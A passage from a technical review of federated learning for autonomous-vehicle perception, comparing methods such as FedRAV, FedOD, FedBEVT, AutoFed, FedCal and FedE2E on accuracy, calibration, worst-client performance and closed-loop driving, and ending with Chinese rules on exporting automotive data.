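where $\gamma$ sets how much the class mix counts compared with location. In the experiments $\gamma$ was 0.5 and there were five regions.

Within a region, the server builds a model for each vehicle by adding a weighted mixture of its neighbours' models to its own. A small network on the server, called a hypernetwork, learns the mixture weights and can reduce an unhelpful neighbour's weight to near zero. The server mixes the regional models in the same way. To form a region's model, it weights each vehicle by $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the distance between that vehicle's model parameters and the regional average. A vehicle at distance 0.5 counts about 4.5 times as much as one at distance 2. This favours typical vehicles, so the only car in the region that drives at night might have little influence.

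Zhai and colleagues tested classification on German traffic signs and on two collections of vehicle and road-user images, MIO-TCD with 11 classes and Vehicle-10 with ten. Each of 100 simulated vehicles held 20% or 30% of the classes, and 20 vehicles trained in each of 300 rounds. The accuracies were:

| Method | Signs, 20% | Signs, 30% | MIO-TCD, 20% | MIO-TCD, 30% | Vehicle-10, 20% | Vehicle-10, 30% |
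| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg, one model | 85.0 | 84.4 | 63.9 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 69.3 |
| CFL, clustered | 46.4 | 53.3 | 57.2 | 52.8 | 46.3 | 44.9 |
| PACFL, clustered | 79.3 | 71.4 | 88.4 | 81.1 | 86.4 | 78.1 |
| FedRAV | 86.6 | 83.4 | 88.7 | 81.7 | 89.8 | 84.0 |

FedRAV scored up to 28 points higher than FedAvg, but on different test data. Zhai and colleagues tested single models, such as FedAvg's, on the full test set and personalised models, such as FedRAV's, on each vehicle's own test set. If that local set contains only the vehicle's own classes, the model for a car with two of the ten Vehicle-10 classes only has to choose between those two, and guessing would be right about half the time.

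The scores fit this explanation. When each vehicle held three Vehicle-10 classes instead of two, FedAvg improved from 62.2 to 69.3 while FedRAV fell from 89.8 to 84.0. On German signs, where 30% of the classes is about 13, FedAvg scored slightly higher than FedRAV even though FedAvg's test was harder.

PACFL is a fairer comparison because it also produces several models and was tested in the same kind of way. FedRAV led it by 7 to 12 points on signs and 3 to 6 on Vehicle-10, but by less than one point on MIO-TCD. CFL, another clustering method, was the worst method on German signs and MIO-TCD. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to clusters that may contain a single vehicle, leaving it with too little training data.

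The datasets contain no vehicle positions, so Zhai and colleagues generated positions that put vehicles with similar data near each other. The experiment thus assumes the regional similarity that the method relies on. FedRAV also needs each vehicle's position, class counts and individual model, the kind of information PPFLex hides from the server.

### Fitting each client and forgetting the rest

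Su and colleagues measured how much worse a client's model performs on data from elsewhere. Their server held American street images from BDD100K. Two clients held images from Chinese cities (the SODA10M dataset), and two held nuScenes images from Boston and Singapore. They kept trucks, motorcycles and some other vehicle types only at the nuScenes clients. The datasets also differ in cameras and labelling methods, so there may be some concept shift, though the experiment doesn't isolate it.

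Their method, FedOD, gives each client two complete detectors:

1. The server trains a base detector on BDD100K and sends it to the clients.
2. Each client fine-tunes a copy on its own images and returns it.
3. The server averages the returned models with the global model. It then trains the result on BDD100K, both on the labels and to reproduce the client models' features and outputs.
4. Each client keeps the new global model and fine-tunes a second copy as its personal model.

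After three rounds each client runs both detectors and merges their boxes. The mAP scores, averaged over the four clients, were:

| Detector | Client's own data | BDD100K | All data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 21.25 | 25.50 | 22.60 |
| Base model, fine-tuned by the client | 39.83 | 18.95 | 29.33 |
| Global model, round 3 | 35.78 | 24.00 | 33.90 |
| Personal model, after round 3 | 42.90 | 18.18 | 30.35 |
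| Both merged | 42.45 | 22.53 | 34.88 |
| Pooled training | about 42.8 | 26.90 | about 41.3 |

(The approximate figures follow from weighted averages that Su and colleagues report.)

The first fine-tuning nearly doubled the score on the client's own data, partly because the base model's training data had no labelled trucks or motorcycles. It also lowered the score on BDD100K by a quarter. The final personal model matches pooled training on the client's own data but has the lowest score on BDD100K. For the Chinese clients, BDD100K is data from another country, so the drop is a rough measure of how much performance a personalised car might lose when it crosses a border.

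Merging the detectors recovers much of that loss, but the merged output still scores 3 points below the base model on BDD100K. Over all the data, it scores only one point above the global model and about 6 points below pooled training. Its main advantage is on the home data, where it beats the global model by 6.7 points, but it requires the time and memory to run two detectors.

The merging rule also changes confidence. When $T$ boxes from $M$ detectors overlap, the merged box gets the confidence

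$$C = \frac{\min(T,M)}{M\,T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} C_i .$$

Suppose the global model detects a pedestrian with confidence 0.8 and the personal model finds nothing. Then $T=1$ and $M=2$, and the merged confidence is 0.4, so a planner that ignores detections below 0.5 would miss the pedestrian. This could easily happen away from home, where the personal model is weak. Su and colleagues also show a client image on which the global model fails, and attribute the failure to the small number of labelled riders in most of the datasets.

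### Cars, buses and trucks with different cameras

A vehicle's camera positions change much less than its surroundings do. In *FedBEVT*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to combine four camera views into an overhead map of the road and mark the pixels that vehicles occupy. The data came from the CARLA simulator, with front cameras 1.8 metres above the ground on cars, 3.2 on buses and 4.8 on trucks.

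The transformer needs each camera's position and orientation to place image features on the map. A small network converts this calibration into numbers called a positional embedding. FedBEVT's method, FedCaP, keeps this network's weights on the client and averages all other weights across clients.

In one experiment, a bus client had 1,388 training frames, a truck client 1,448 and a car client 6,372. The IoU scores for vehicles, in percent, were:

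| Parts kept local | Bus | Truck | Car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything (each client alone) | 5.42 | 4.16 | 30.48 |
| Nothing (FedAvg) | 16.29 | 11.10 | 34.86 |
| Attention layers (FedTP) | 10.72 | 8.82 | 33.50 |
| Image encoder (FedRep) | 19.40 | 14.20 | 34.37 |
| Camera-position network (FedCaP) | 19.32 | 15.01 | 35.44 |

Training together through FedAvg helped the bus and truck more than any later choice of which model parts to keep local. FedCaP added three to four points for them and 0.6 for the car, while keeping the attention layers local did worse than sharing the whole model. The best scores for the bus and truck are still low. In a separate test with 24 clients that each held one or two driving scenarios, FedCaP scored higher than FedAvg for 20 clients.

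Song and colleagues also ran each FedCaP model on the other vehicles' test images:

| Test images | Bus's model | Truck's model | Car's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bus | 19.32 | 17.48 | 13.71 |
| Truck | 13.01 | 15.01 | 8.89 |
| Car | 26.94 | 25.26 | 35.44 |

Each model did best on its own vehicle's images. The car's model did worse than the single FedAvg model on bus and truck images, but the bus and truck models did better than FedAvg on each other's images. Keeping more of the network local made the drops in performance larger. On truck images, the car's model scored 8.89 with a local camera-position network, 4.48 with a local image encoder and 2.10 with local attention layers.

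These losses matter less than those in FedOD, because a vehicle's type does not change. Song and colleagues argue that a vehicle's camera arrangement typically stays the same after production, so its training data resemble its later input. This argument does not cover the vehicle's surroundings. All their simulated drives had the same weather, so the experiment does not show whether the local part would still fit in rain.

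Vehicles can also differ in the number of cameras. Song and colleagues let such vehicles train together by masking the areas of the map that a vehicle's cameras cannot see. With FedAvg, a client with three cameras scored 15.50 when it could train only on the camera positions it shared with other clients. The mask raised its score to 19.20, and adding FedCaP raised it to 20.89. A client with one front camera scored highest without the mask, at 34.14 compared with 30.17 with it, because it could learn from the other clients' front cameras.

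Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Federated Learning Framework for Cooperative Perception*, used the same vehicle data and the same transformer but kept no parts local. They add a penalty to each client's loss:

$$0.1 \cdot D_{\text{KL}} \cdot \lVert w - w_t\rVert^2 .$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the local model's predictions are from the global model's. The penalty works like FedProx's but is stronger for clients whose predictions differ more. The server also uses SCAFFOLD-style corrections and weights each client's contribution to them by the same divergence. The scores for four clients were:

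| Method | Bus | Truck | Car A | Car B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each client alone | 5.42 | 4.16 | 13.15 | 9.41 |
| FedCaP | 10.32 | 7.33 | 18.40 | 16.16 |
| Reweighting and penalty | 10.72 | 15.91 | 21.30 | 19.35 |

If the comparison is sound, a federation can handle different camera heights better by controlling drift than by keeping part of the model local, but there are two reasons to doubt the comparison. Zhang and colleagues report each client's score at its best round, which was round 235 for the bus and round 100 for car B, and the scores fell afterwards. The four results may not have come from the same round, so a carmaker that shipped one model might not get them all. They also say the two cars' training sets have 11,636 and 7,142 frames, but beside the results they list 2,140 and 1,384, the sizes Song and colleagues used. If their method trained on the larger sets, some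 of its lead over the older scores comes from extra data.

### Vehicles with missing sensors

A vehicle may lack a sensor altogether, or one may break. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AutoFed*, trained one global model to detect vehicles from lidar and radar, and they adjusted the data and the averaging to deal with such differences:

- An autoencoder, a network trained beforehand to reconstruct one sensor's data from the other's, fills in the missing lidar or radar input.
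- When the model gives a region without a label more than a set probability of containing a vehicle, the loss for that region becomes zero. Drivers who label only some of the vehicles then do less damage.
- The server averages only the 40% of clients whose weights are closest to one another.

The second adjustment deals with a label conflict that does not require local models. A client with missing van labels is not using a different definition of a van, so a personalised model would only learn its omissions. However, the results are sensitive to the probability threshold. Average precision was highest at 0.1 and fell to around zero at 0.3.

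Twenty clients held data that one vehicle had recorded around Oxford. AutoFed reached an average precision of 0.71 at 50% overlap, compared with 0.68 for FedAvg and 0.58 for FedProx. Its score fell to 0.57 without radar and to 0.12 without lidar. AutoFed's autoencoder therefore does little for a car that has only radar. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the model relies mostly on lidar because most vehicles in the recordings are nearby.

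The full system scored 0.731 in this test. Removing one component at a time lowered the score to 0.707 without the modified loss, 0.692 without the autoencoder and 0.542 without client selection. FedAvg has none of the three components, yet it scored 0.68 in the main comparison, higher than the system without client selection. Some other difference between the runs must have affected the scores, so the contribution of client selection is uncertain.

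Client selection could also worsen perception in the conditions that matter most for safety. If only a few vehicles record snow, their weights may be so far from the others' that the server leaves them out. Zheng and colleagues simulated bad weather in the lidar data and measured 0.65 in fog and 0.63 in both rain and snow. They argue that the model has learned from unusual conditions, but they also simulated bad weather in the clients' data, where it was common. A fleet in which 5% of cars encounter snow would be a harder test.

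### Borders, weather and the cost of testing

Of the studies that produced several models, only two, by Su and colleagues and by Song and colleagues, tested the models outside their home domain. Both found large drops in performance for at least some models. FedRAV did not test any vehicle's model on another vehicle's test set, so its high scores do not show how a car trained on two kinds of road user would perform on the other eight. Zhang and colleagues likewise scored each client only on its own test set.

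A car can detect when it crosses a border, so if the maker has trained an output layer for each country, the car can switch layers and keep the same shared body. This suits traffic signs, because the rules change there. Weather has no such boundary, and a car from a dry region has no rain-trained part to switch to unless another client has supplied one. Fine-tuning on dry roads may also have reduced the shared model's accuracy in rain, just as it lowered the clients' scores on BDD100K.

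The experiments therefore support small local parts matched to something that stays with the car, such as its cameras, more than complete local models matched to a region. The results of Zhang and colleagues leave open whether even those parts are necessary.

Every additional model also needs its own tests. If a developer wants to measure pedestrian recall at night to within about 3 percentage points, and the true recall is 80%, the standard error with $n$ labelled pedestrians is $\sqrt{0.8 \cdot 0.2/n}$, so the test needs about 700 of them. Five regions and three vehicle types make 15 models, which together need 10,500 pedestrians at night, with each model's 700 coming from its own region and vehicle type. Personal models for 100,000 cars would need 70 million, and every further round of training would change the models again. NVIDIA cites approval costs as a drawback of country-specific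 models, and a personal model for each car would multiply those costs.

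## Tests of calibration, worst-case performance and driving outcomes

Most federated driving studies score perception by mIoU or mAP averaged over classes. These averages don't show whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy, how the model performs for the client it serves worst, or how a car drives when it relies on the model. Researchers have measured all three in federated learning, but they have tested calibration and worst-client performance almost entirely on small photographs, text and tables, and driving outcomes only in simulation.

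### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and success rate over all confidence bins, can hide a large error in a rare class. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 detections:

| Confidence | Detections | Real objects | Success rate | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 800 | 704 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The ECE is small, at 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036, but the detector could still be badly calibrated for pedestrians. Suppose the upper bin holds 700 car detections, of which 644 are real, and 100 pedestrian detections, of which 60 are real. The detector is then underconfident by 0.02 about cars and overconfident by 0.30 about pedestrians, but the bin's overall gap is only 0.02 because most of its detections are cars.

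ECE also does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. An overconfident detector can make the car brake for pedestrians who are not there, while an underconfident one can give real pedestrians scores so low that a planner may ignore them.

Driving research already uses these measurements. In *Can We Trust You?*, Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019) found that a lidar detector gave poorly calibrated uncertainties, and they reduced the errors considerably with three recalibration methods. Their work did not involve federated training. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) lists ECE among its metrics, along with maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin.

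### How label skew distorts confidence

*CalFAT* (2022) proves in a lemma that label skew alone can change the correct class probabilities for the same input. In the earlier example, a dim upright shape was a pedestrian with probability 0.8 in the city and 0.1 on the motorway.

If a fleet meets equally many of these shapes in both places, and the model cannot distinguish the two places, its best prediction is 0.45 everywhere. The ECE on these shapes is then zero over the whole fleet, but 0.35 in the city and 0.35 on the motorway. A city car whose planner ignores anything below 0.5 would ignore them all, although four in five are people. Pooled training gives the same prediction, so better averaging cannot help. For this reason, Peng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *FedCal*, distinguish global calibration, measured on all clients' data together, from local calibration, measured on each client's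 own data.

Federated training can itself introduce errors. According to *FedCC* (2026), local models trained under label skew overwhelmingly predict the classes most common in their client's data. FedDF, a distillation method that averages the clients' predictions, passes this bias on to the shared model.

Peng and colleagues also prove a lower bound on global calibration error. Let $G$ limit how far any client's class mix lies from the fleet's, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. For some loss with curvature constant $\mu$, the error after $R$ rounds is then at least of order

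$$\frac{\sqrt{G/2}}{\mu R^2} .$$

They conclude that miscalibration persists even when label skew is limited. But the bound shrinks with the inverse square of the number of rounds, so it limits how fast calibration can improve without proving that the error is permanent. The proof also assumes that the model with the lowest pooled loss is perfectly calibrated, but centrally trained neural networks are often overconfident or underconfident.

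### Correcting confidence without pooling data

Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, divides the model's raw scores by a number $T$. With $T=2$, the confidence for a raw score of 2.2 falls from 0.90 to 0.75. Scaling doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. A developer normally chooses $T$ using validation data from all conditions, but a federation cannot collect that data in one place.

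In FedCal, each client instead trains a small network on its own data to remap the scores without changing their order. The server averages these networks after lining up their corresponding neurons. Peng and colleagues tested this on four image-classification datasets with 20 clients, five of them training in each round. They controlled label skew with a parameter $\beta$, where smaller values mean more skew. The global ECE scores, in percent, were:

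| Dataset | Uncorrected, mild skew (β = 1) | Uncorrected, strong skew (β = 0.1) | FedCal, strong skew | Temperature from pooled validation data, strong skew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.50 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.74 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.12 | 7.81 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.61 | 12.48 | 4.51 | 3.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.45 | 31.78 | 10.72 | 4.82 |

On CIFAR-10, averaging the temperatures that clients had fitted separately gave an ECE of 13.34, slightly worse than no correction. On MNIST with strong skew, FedProx, which corrects client drift, raised accuracy from 81.0% to 89.9% but still had an ECE of 3.19, which FedCal reduced to 1.07. Every error margin in Peng and colleagues' ECE table is about 24% of the score. Repeated runs would be unlikely to produce such a constant ratio, so the margins are a poor guide to how much the results vary between runs.

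Maddock, Cormode and Maple (2025), in *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration*, tested FedCal on seven datasets and obtained less favourable results. They measured classwise ECE, which averages the calibration gaps computed separately for each class's probability. On CIFAR-10, FedCal reduced the error from 8.11% to 4.39%, while a single shared temperature reduced it to 2.43%. On four of the seven datasets, FedCal's error was higher than the uncorrected model's. They ran FedCal only after training, while Peng and colleagues synchronised it during training, which may explain part of the disagreement.

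In the method Maddock and colleagues prefer, each client reports how many predictions were right and how many were wrong for each class and confidence bin, and the server adds up the counts. If every client reports, the totals match those from pooled data, so skew does little harm. If only a few report, the correction fits their classes and can lower accuracy. Maddock and colleagues therefore weight the correction for each class by the share of that class's examples covered by the counts. For example, with counts for 20% of the fleet's cyclists, a model confidence of 0.6 and a corrected value of 0.9 would give 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. On CIFAR-10 this weighted version scored 2.50%.

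When clients add noise to protect privacy, Maddock and colleagues instead recommend the shared temperature, because noise distorts a single number least. With this noise, FedCal's calibration error on CIFAR-10 rose to 10.0%, which was worse than with no correction.

A developer can also improve calibration during training. *Unlocking the Potential of Model Calibration in Federated Learning* (2024) proposes adding a calibration penalty to each client's loss and adjusting its strength based on how similar the client's model is to the global one. The penalty works with FedProx, SCAFFOLD, FedDyn and FedNova.

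*FedSI* (2024), which estimates uncertainty by treating some of the network's weights as random, and Peng and colleagues both cite autonomous driving as a reason for wanting trustworthy confidence, but neither tests it on driving data. Object detection also has a problem that doesn't arise in their classification tests. ECE covers only the detections a model makes, so a pedestrian the detector misses has no confidence score and doesn't affect the ECE.

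### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Conformalized Neural Networks for Federated Uncertainty Quantification under Dual Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on the standard procedure, for which the developer keeps $n$ labelled examples out of training:

1. Give each example a score that is high when the model did badly, such as one minus the probability of the correct class.
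2. Sort the scores and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 90th smallest.
3. For a new object, put every class whose score is no higher than this threshold into the set.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.3. When the model assigns a shape a probability of 0.5 for post and 0.45 for pedestrian, the set includes both labels, and the planner can act on the possibility of a pedestrian.

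The guarantee holds on average over all objects. If pedestrians at night make up 5% of objects, the prediction sets could contain the right label for only half of them and for 92% of everything else, and overall coverage would still be about 90%. The guarantee also requires the new object to be exchangeable with the held-out examples, meaning roughly that it comes from the same distribution.

Federated conformal prediction must choose a threshold without pooling clients' scores, and non-IID data makes a common threshold unfair to some clients. *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (2026) compared methods on synthetic and tabular data. Thresholds from local data alone gave highly variable coverage, and an earlier federated method missed the coverage target because it did not correct for differences between clients. The paper's personalised thresholds varied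 little but still missed the target slightly. In a test with four clients, *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (2026) found that both federated and centralised versions of ordinary conformal prediction left some groups of inputs below their target. Calibrating explicitly for the groups brought all of them close to it. The paper also tested on CIFAR-10 with a 90% target, but used no driving data.

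*FedCF* (2025) aims to keep the difference in coverage between groups within a chosen limit $c$. Its prediction sets are useful only if the $K$ clients together hold at least $2K/c$ calibration examples of every group and class. For a limit of 0.1, a hundred cars would together need 2,000 labelled pedestrians at night, while five data centres would need 100.

### Training for the worst-served client

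Calibration tells a planner how far to trust a weak prediction but does not improve it. For that, developers can change the objective of training, which in FedAvg is an average weighted by data volume. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, point out that people may use a model in a different mix of conditions from the one in the training data. They therefore minimise the loss under the least favourable mix:

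$$\min_w \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \sum_k \lambda_k F_k(w) .$$

Here $F_k$ is client $k$'s loss, and the weights $\lambda_k$ are non-negative and sum to one. Training alternates between lowering the weighted loss and raising the weights of clients with high losses. If $\Lambda$ contains every possible set of weights, the maximum puts all the weight on one client, because the sum is linear in $\lambda$, and the objective equals the highest client loss. *A Unified Framework for Fair and Personalized Decentralized Learning under Communication Constraints* (2026) also shows this for clients with their own models.

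Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, proposed a softer version, called q-fair federated learning:

$$\min_w \sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1} F_k(w)^{q+1} ,$$

where $p_k$ is usually the client's share of the data. Differentiating this multiplies each client's gradient by $F_k^q$. With $q=1$, a client with a loss of 2 has four times the influence of an equally large client with a loss of 0.5. Setting $q=0$ gives FedAvg's objective, and a very large $q$ approaches the agnostic one. In the earlier two-client example, with losses $\tfrac12 w^2$ and $2(w-10)^2$, the optima are:

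| Objective | Best weight | Client 1's loss | Client 2's loss | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss (q = 0) | 8 | 32 | 8 | 20 |
| q = 1 | 7.16 | 25.6 | 16.1 | 20.9 |
| q = 5 | 6.81 | 23.2 | 20.4 | 21.8 |
| Agnostic | 6.67 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

In experiments, the agnostic objective (Mohri and colleagues) and the q-fair objective (Li and colleagues) usually lowered average accuracy only slightly compared with ordinary training. The scores below are accuracies in percent, with ordinary training listed first.

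| Data | Worst-served group | Group accuracy | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census incomes, Mohri and colleagues | People with doctorates | 69.6 → 71.5 | 82.1 → 80.1 |
| Clothing photographs, Mohri and colleagues | Shirts | 71.2 → 74.5 | 81.8 → 82.3 |
| Synthetic, Li and colleagues | Worst 10% of clients | 18.8 → 31.1 | 80.8 → 79.0 |
| "Vehicle", Li and colleagues | Worst 10% of clients | 43.0 → 69.9 | 87.3 → 87.7 |
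| Tweets, Li and colleagues | Worst 10% of clients | 15.9 → 23.0 | 65.1 → 66.5 |
| Shakespeare, Li and colleagues | Worst 10% of clients | 39.7 → 42.1 | 51.1 → 52.1 |

Overall performance fell more for a language model that Mohri and colleagues trained on film dialogue and documents. Perplexity, for which lower is better, improved from 97.0 to 86.3 on documents, the worse domain, but rose from 68.2 to 80.0 overall. When Li and colleagues compared the two objectives directly, theirs did slightly better on the worst group in both tests. For shirts, accuracy was 66.0% with ordinary training, 71.4% with the agnostic objective and 74.7% with their highest $q$, while average accuracy fell from 78.8% to 77.1%.

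There appears to be no published test of either objective on driving perception. The "Vehicle" data come from a distributed sensor network, and the model is a linear classifier with two classes. A fleet would also have to decide what counts as a client. Mohri and colleagues advise against treating each client as a domain when there are very many clients, because the model may generalise poorly, and suggest grouping similar clients. For a fleet, "city at night" would be a more sensible domain than a single car.

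Even when domains are well chosen, the one with the highest loss is not always the one that training can improve most. Night images are hard even for detectors trained on them, and a car with wrong labels has a high loss that no correct model can reduce. Both would draw weight away from other clients. Pedestrians could also remain a small part of the loss within each domain, so reducing the loss in the worst domain would not guarantee better pedestrian recall.

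The worst-client objective is also harder to train. When several clients have similar losses, noise can change which one is worst from round to round, and training may oscillate, according to *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026). The paper also argues that optimising the worst client's performance cannot by itself control safety violations, and adds limits that every client must meet.

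### Domains that no client has recorded

The agnostic objective covers any mix of the clients' domains, so it protects a fleet trained in dry weather in several countries against a change in how much of the driving takes place in each country. Its worst-case bound does not apply if a car drives into snow, because no mix of dry-weather domains includes snow. *FedCF*'s coverage guarantee has the same limit, because it assumes that each new example is exchangeable with some client's calibration data. *Conformalized Neural Networks for Federated Uncertainty Quantification under Dual Heterogeneity* evaluates its shared threshold on a common test set for all clients, so it does not test this case.

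If only the class proportions change between domains, a developer can reweight the calibration scores to match the new proportions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that conformal coverage then still holds, provided that each class looks the same as before and every class in the new domain also occurs in the calibration data. *Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift* (2023) gives a coverage guarantee for the federated case. These guarantees could apply when a car moves from motorways to a city if the fleet had recorded enough cyclists, but they would not cover e-scooters if no client had labelled any.

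Reweighting can also handle a change in the images themselves, but only if the developer knows how much more likely each image is in the new domain than in the old one, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes. Nobody knows this ratio for street scenes. For snowy images it may be infinite, because a fleet on dry roads would never record one.

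The same paper proves that if images and labels can both change without restriction, no method can find the right threshold for every class without labels from the new domain. Unlabelled images may still help in practice, as they did when SiloBN's normalisation statistics were recomputed in rain, but they do not guarantee the right thresholds. A carmaker that wants that guarantee for snow therefore needs labelled images of snow.

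### Driving with a federated model

A detection score does not measure how errors affect driving. Open-loop tests compare a model's outputs with recordings, so a mistake in one frame has no effect on the next. In a closed-loop test, the model controls the car, and its mistakes change its later sensor inputs. A steady heading error of one degree moves a car almost 0.9 metres sideways over 50 metres, and the model must then steer from a position that may not occur in its training data.

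According to *FedE2E*, a study by Lian and López, earlier federated work on end-to-end driving mostly measured open-loop errors in steering or control. Lian and López instead tested closed-loop driving in the CARLA simulator. Their data come from four simulated towns, each with 72,459 to 125,655 training samples. The network receives front and rear camera images, the car's speed and a navigation command, and outputs steering and acceleration directly.

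Three clients each train a model on one town and upload it once. The server has its own labelled data from a fourth town and combines the models by distillation, in which a new "student" model learns to imitate the clients' models:

1. The server runs its images through each client model and replaces the model's batch-normalisation mean and variance with values for those images. All learned weights stay fixed.
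2. It finds a rotation for each client model that makes its internal features line up as closely as possible with the student's. Independently trained networks can encode the same scene in different directions.
3. For each token, a piece of the network's representation of the scene, it averages the clients' features and gives more weight to those that agree with the others.
4. It trains the student to match the averaged features and also to reproduce the driving actions recorded in its own data.

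Weighting by agreement could suppress knowledge that only one client has, such as how to handle a certain hazard. Half of the weight is always shared equally, but if two clients agree and the third differs, the third gets a weight of about 0.2 instead of 0.33. Because the method rescales the agreement scores for each token, a slight difference lowers the weight as much as a big one.

Lian and López tested all models on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. The Driving Score combines the share of each route that the car completes with a penalty factor for infractions, where 1 means none. The averages over three random seeds were:

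| Model | Driving Score | Successful routes (%) | Route completed (%) | Infraction factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg, 1 round | 7.05 | 0.0 | 8.45 | 0.93 |
| FedProx, 1 round | 26.32 | 1.8 | 58.39 | 0.47 |
| Best single town | 50.01 | 18.8 | 69.52 | 0.71 |
| FedDF, 1 round | 51.78 | 20.6 | 69.73 | 0.73 |
| *FedE2E*, 1 round | 55.85 | 24.7 | 71.51 | 0.78 |
| FedAvg, 5 rounds | 58.54 | 25.0 | 78.20 | 0.74 |
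| *FedE2E*, then FedAvg, 5 rounds | 60.35 | 27.0 | 79.52 | 0.75 |
| Pooled training | 63.30 | 29.2 | 80.08 | 0.78 |

FedAvg has the best infraction factor after one round only because its car barely moves. Five rounds raise its Driving Score from 7 to 58.5, so most of the shortfall came from averaging just once after long local training. *FedE2E* is still 1.8 points ahead after five rounds, compared with a standard deviation of 1.4 for FedAvg. Its more elaborate procedure therefore matters most for companies that can share a model only once.

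Recomputing the normalisation statistics added 3.0 points to the one-round score, aligning the features added 5.1, and weighting by agreement added 1.4. The gain from recomputing the statistics is consistent with the FedDrive results, where using statistics from the wrong domain caused much of the harm.

After five rounds, *FedE2E* is still 3 points below pooled training. There is no control in which each client holds a mixture of towns, so it is unclear how much of that gap comes from differences between the towns. Lian and López do not report scores by town, so the results do not show whether the shared model drives badly in any one of them. All of these models drive poorly, and even the pooled model completes fewer than a third of the routes successfully.

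The scores also cannot measure perception separately. One network turns images into steering and acceleration, so a collision may happen because the network missed a pedestrian or because it recognised the pedestrian but braked too late. The benchmark's emergency-braking scenarios come closest to a test of hazard detection. After one round, *FedE2E* succeeded in 28% of them, compared with 21% for the best single-town model and 33% for pooled training, but success still depends on both detecting the hazard and reacting to it.

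The research group HABES presented *A Federated Perception Architecture for Robust Safety-Relevant Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* in April 2026 at CARS, a workshop on critical automotive applications. The architecture separates perception from control. Ten simulated cars in CARLA adapted YOLOv8 detectors to their own non-IID data, and a specialised detector for roadside poles supplemented the general one. To limit drift, the server combined the cars' updates using a rule inspired by FedProx. HABES reports more stable and consistent detection across the vehicles, but its announcement gives no figures. The study also measures only detection quality in a shared environment, so it does not show whether better detection prevented collisions.

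### What driving papers usually omit

Federated driving papers usually don't report calibration error, the score of the worst client or condition, recall for pedestrians and cyclists at the confidence threshold the planner would use, or closed-loop driving results. Cherukuri and colleagues describe their evaluation as holistic, and it covers accuracy, computing cost, resolution, weather, lighting and client participation, but not calibration, the worst client or driving outcomes. Some studies report separate scores for each client or domain, as Verhoog and colleagues did for Boston and Singapore, but they still train and choose methods mainly by the average score.

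Most of the missing figures could be calculated without new training. Computing mAP already requires the confidence and class of every detection, and researchers often have the weather and time of day as well. They would still need enough detections of rare objects. In a confidence bin where 90% of detections are correct, measuring that rate with a standard error of 0.02 takes 225 detections. Ten such bins for pedestrians at night would take 2,250.

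Closed-loop results require more work because a perception model does not drive by itself. An experimenter could connect a federated detector and one trained on pooled data to the same fixed planner in CARLA, run both on the same routes, and count collisions with pedestrians by day and at night. Any difference would then come from perception, whereas *FedE2E* cannot separate the effects of perception from those of control.

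## Federated training across borders in industry

Nearly every experiment so far used data that the researchers could have pooled. Carmakers and their suppliers often cannot pool theirs, because laws bar some recordings made in one country from leaving it without official approval. These laws also affect what a company may send between its data centres in place of the recordings.

### What the law restricts

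China restricts the export of road footage that counts as "important data", which includes video from outside the car that shows faces or number plates. Under automotive provisions that took effect in October 2021, companies must store such data in China and pass a government security assessment before sending any abroad, according to Pillsbury's *China Regulation on Automobile Data Security*. In February 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and seven other government bodies published guidelines with more detailed criteria, as SESEC's *China Issues Guidelines (2026 Edition) to Regulate Cross-Border Automotive Data Transfers* (2026) reports.

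Under China's guidelines on automotive data, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data*, a company exports data when it sends recordings abroad or when someone abroad views or downloads recordings stored in China. For example, it exports a file stored in Shanghai when an engineer in Munich opens it.

Data count as important if they meet any one of the criteria for their type. The table lists the main criteria, taken from *「自動車データ越境セキュリティガイドライン（2026年版）」および「個人情報越境認証弁法」など法規定の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide by JETRO, Japan's trade-promotion agency.

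| Criterion | Camera and lidar recordings | Training sets and extracted features | Algorithm parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reveals military zones, government offices or similar sites | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comes from 100,000 or more vehicles in China | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contains 2,000 or more hours of real footage, or derives from it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contains 10 million or more original images, or derives from them | Yes | Yes | No |
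| Shows a face at least 32 pixels across, or a plate at least 16 | Yes | No | No |
| Comes from a major state research programme | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relates to driving automation work that won a provincial or ministerial award | No | Yes | Yes |
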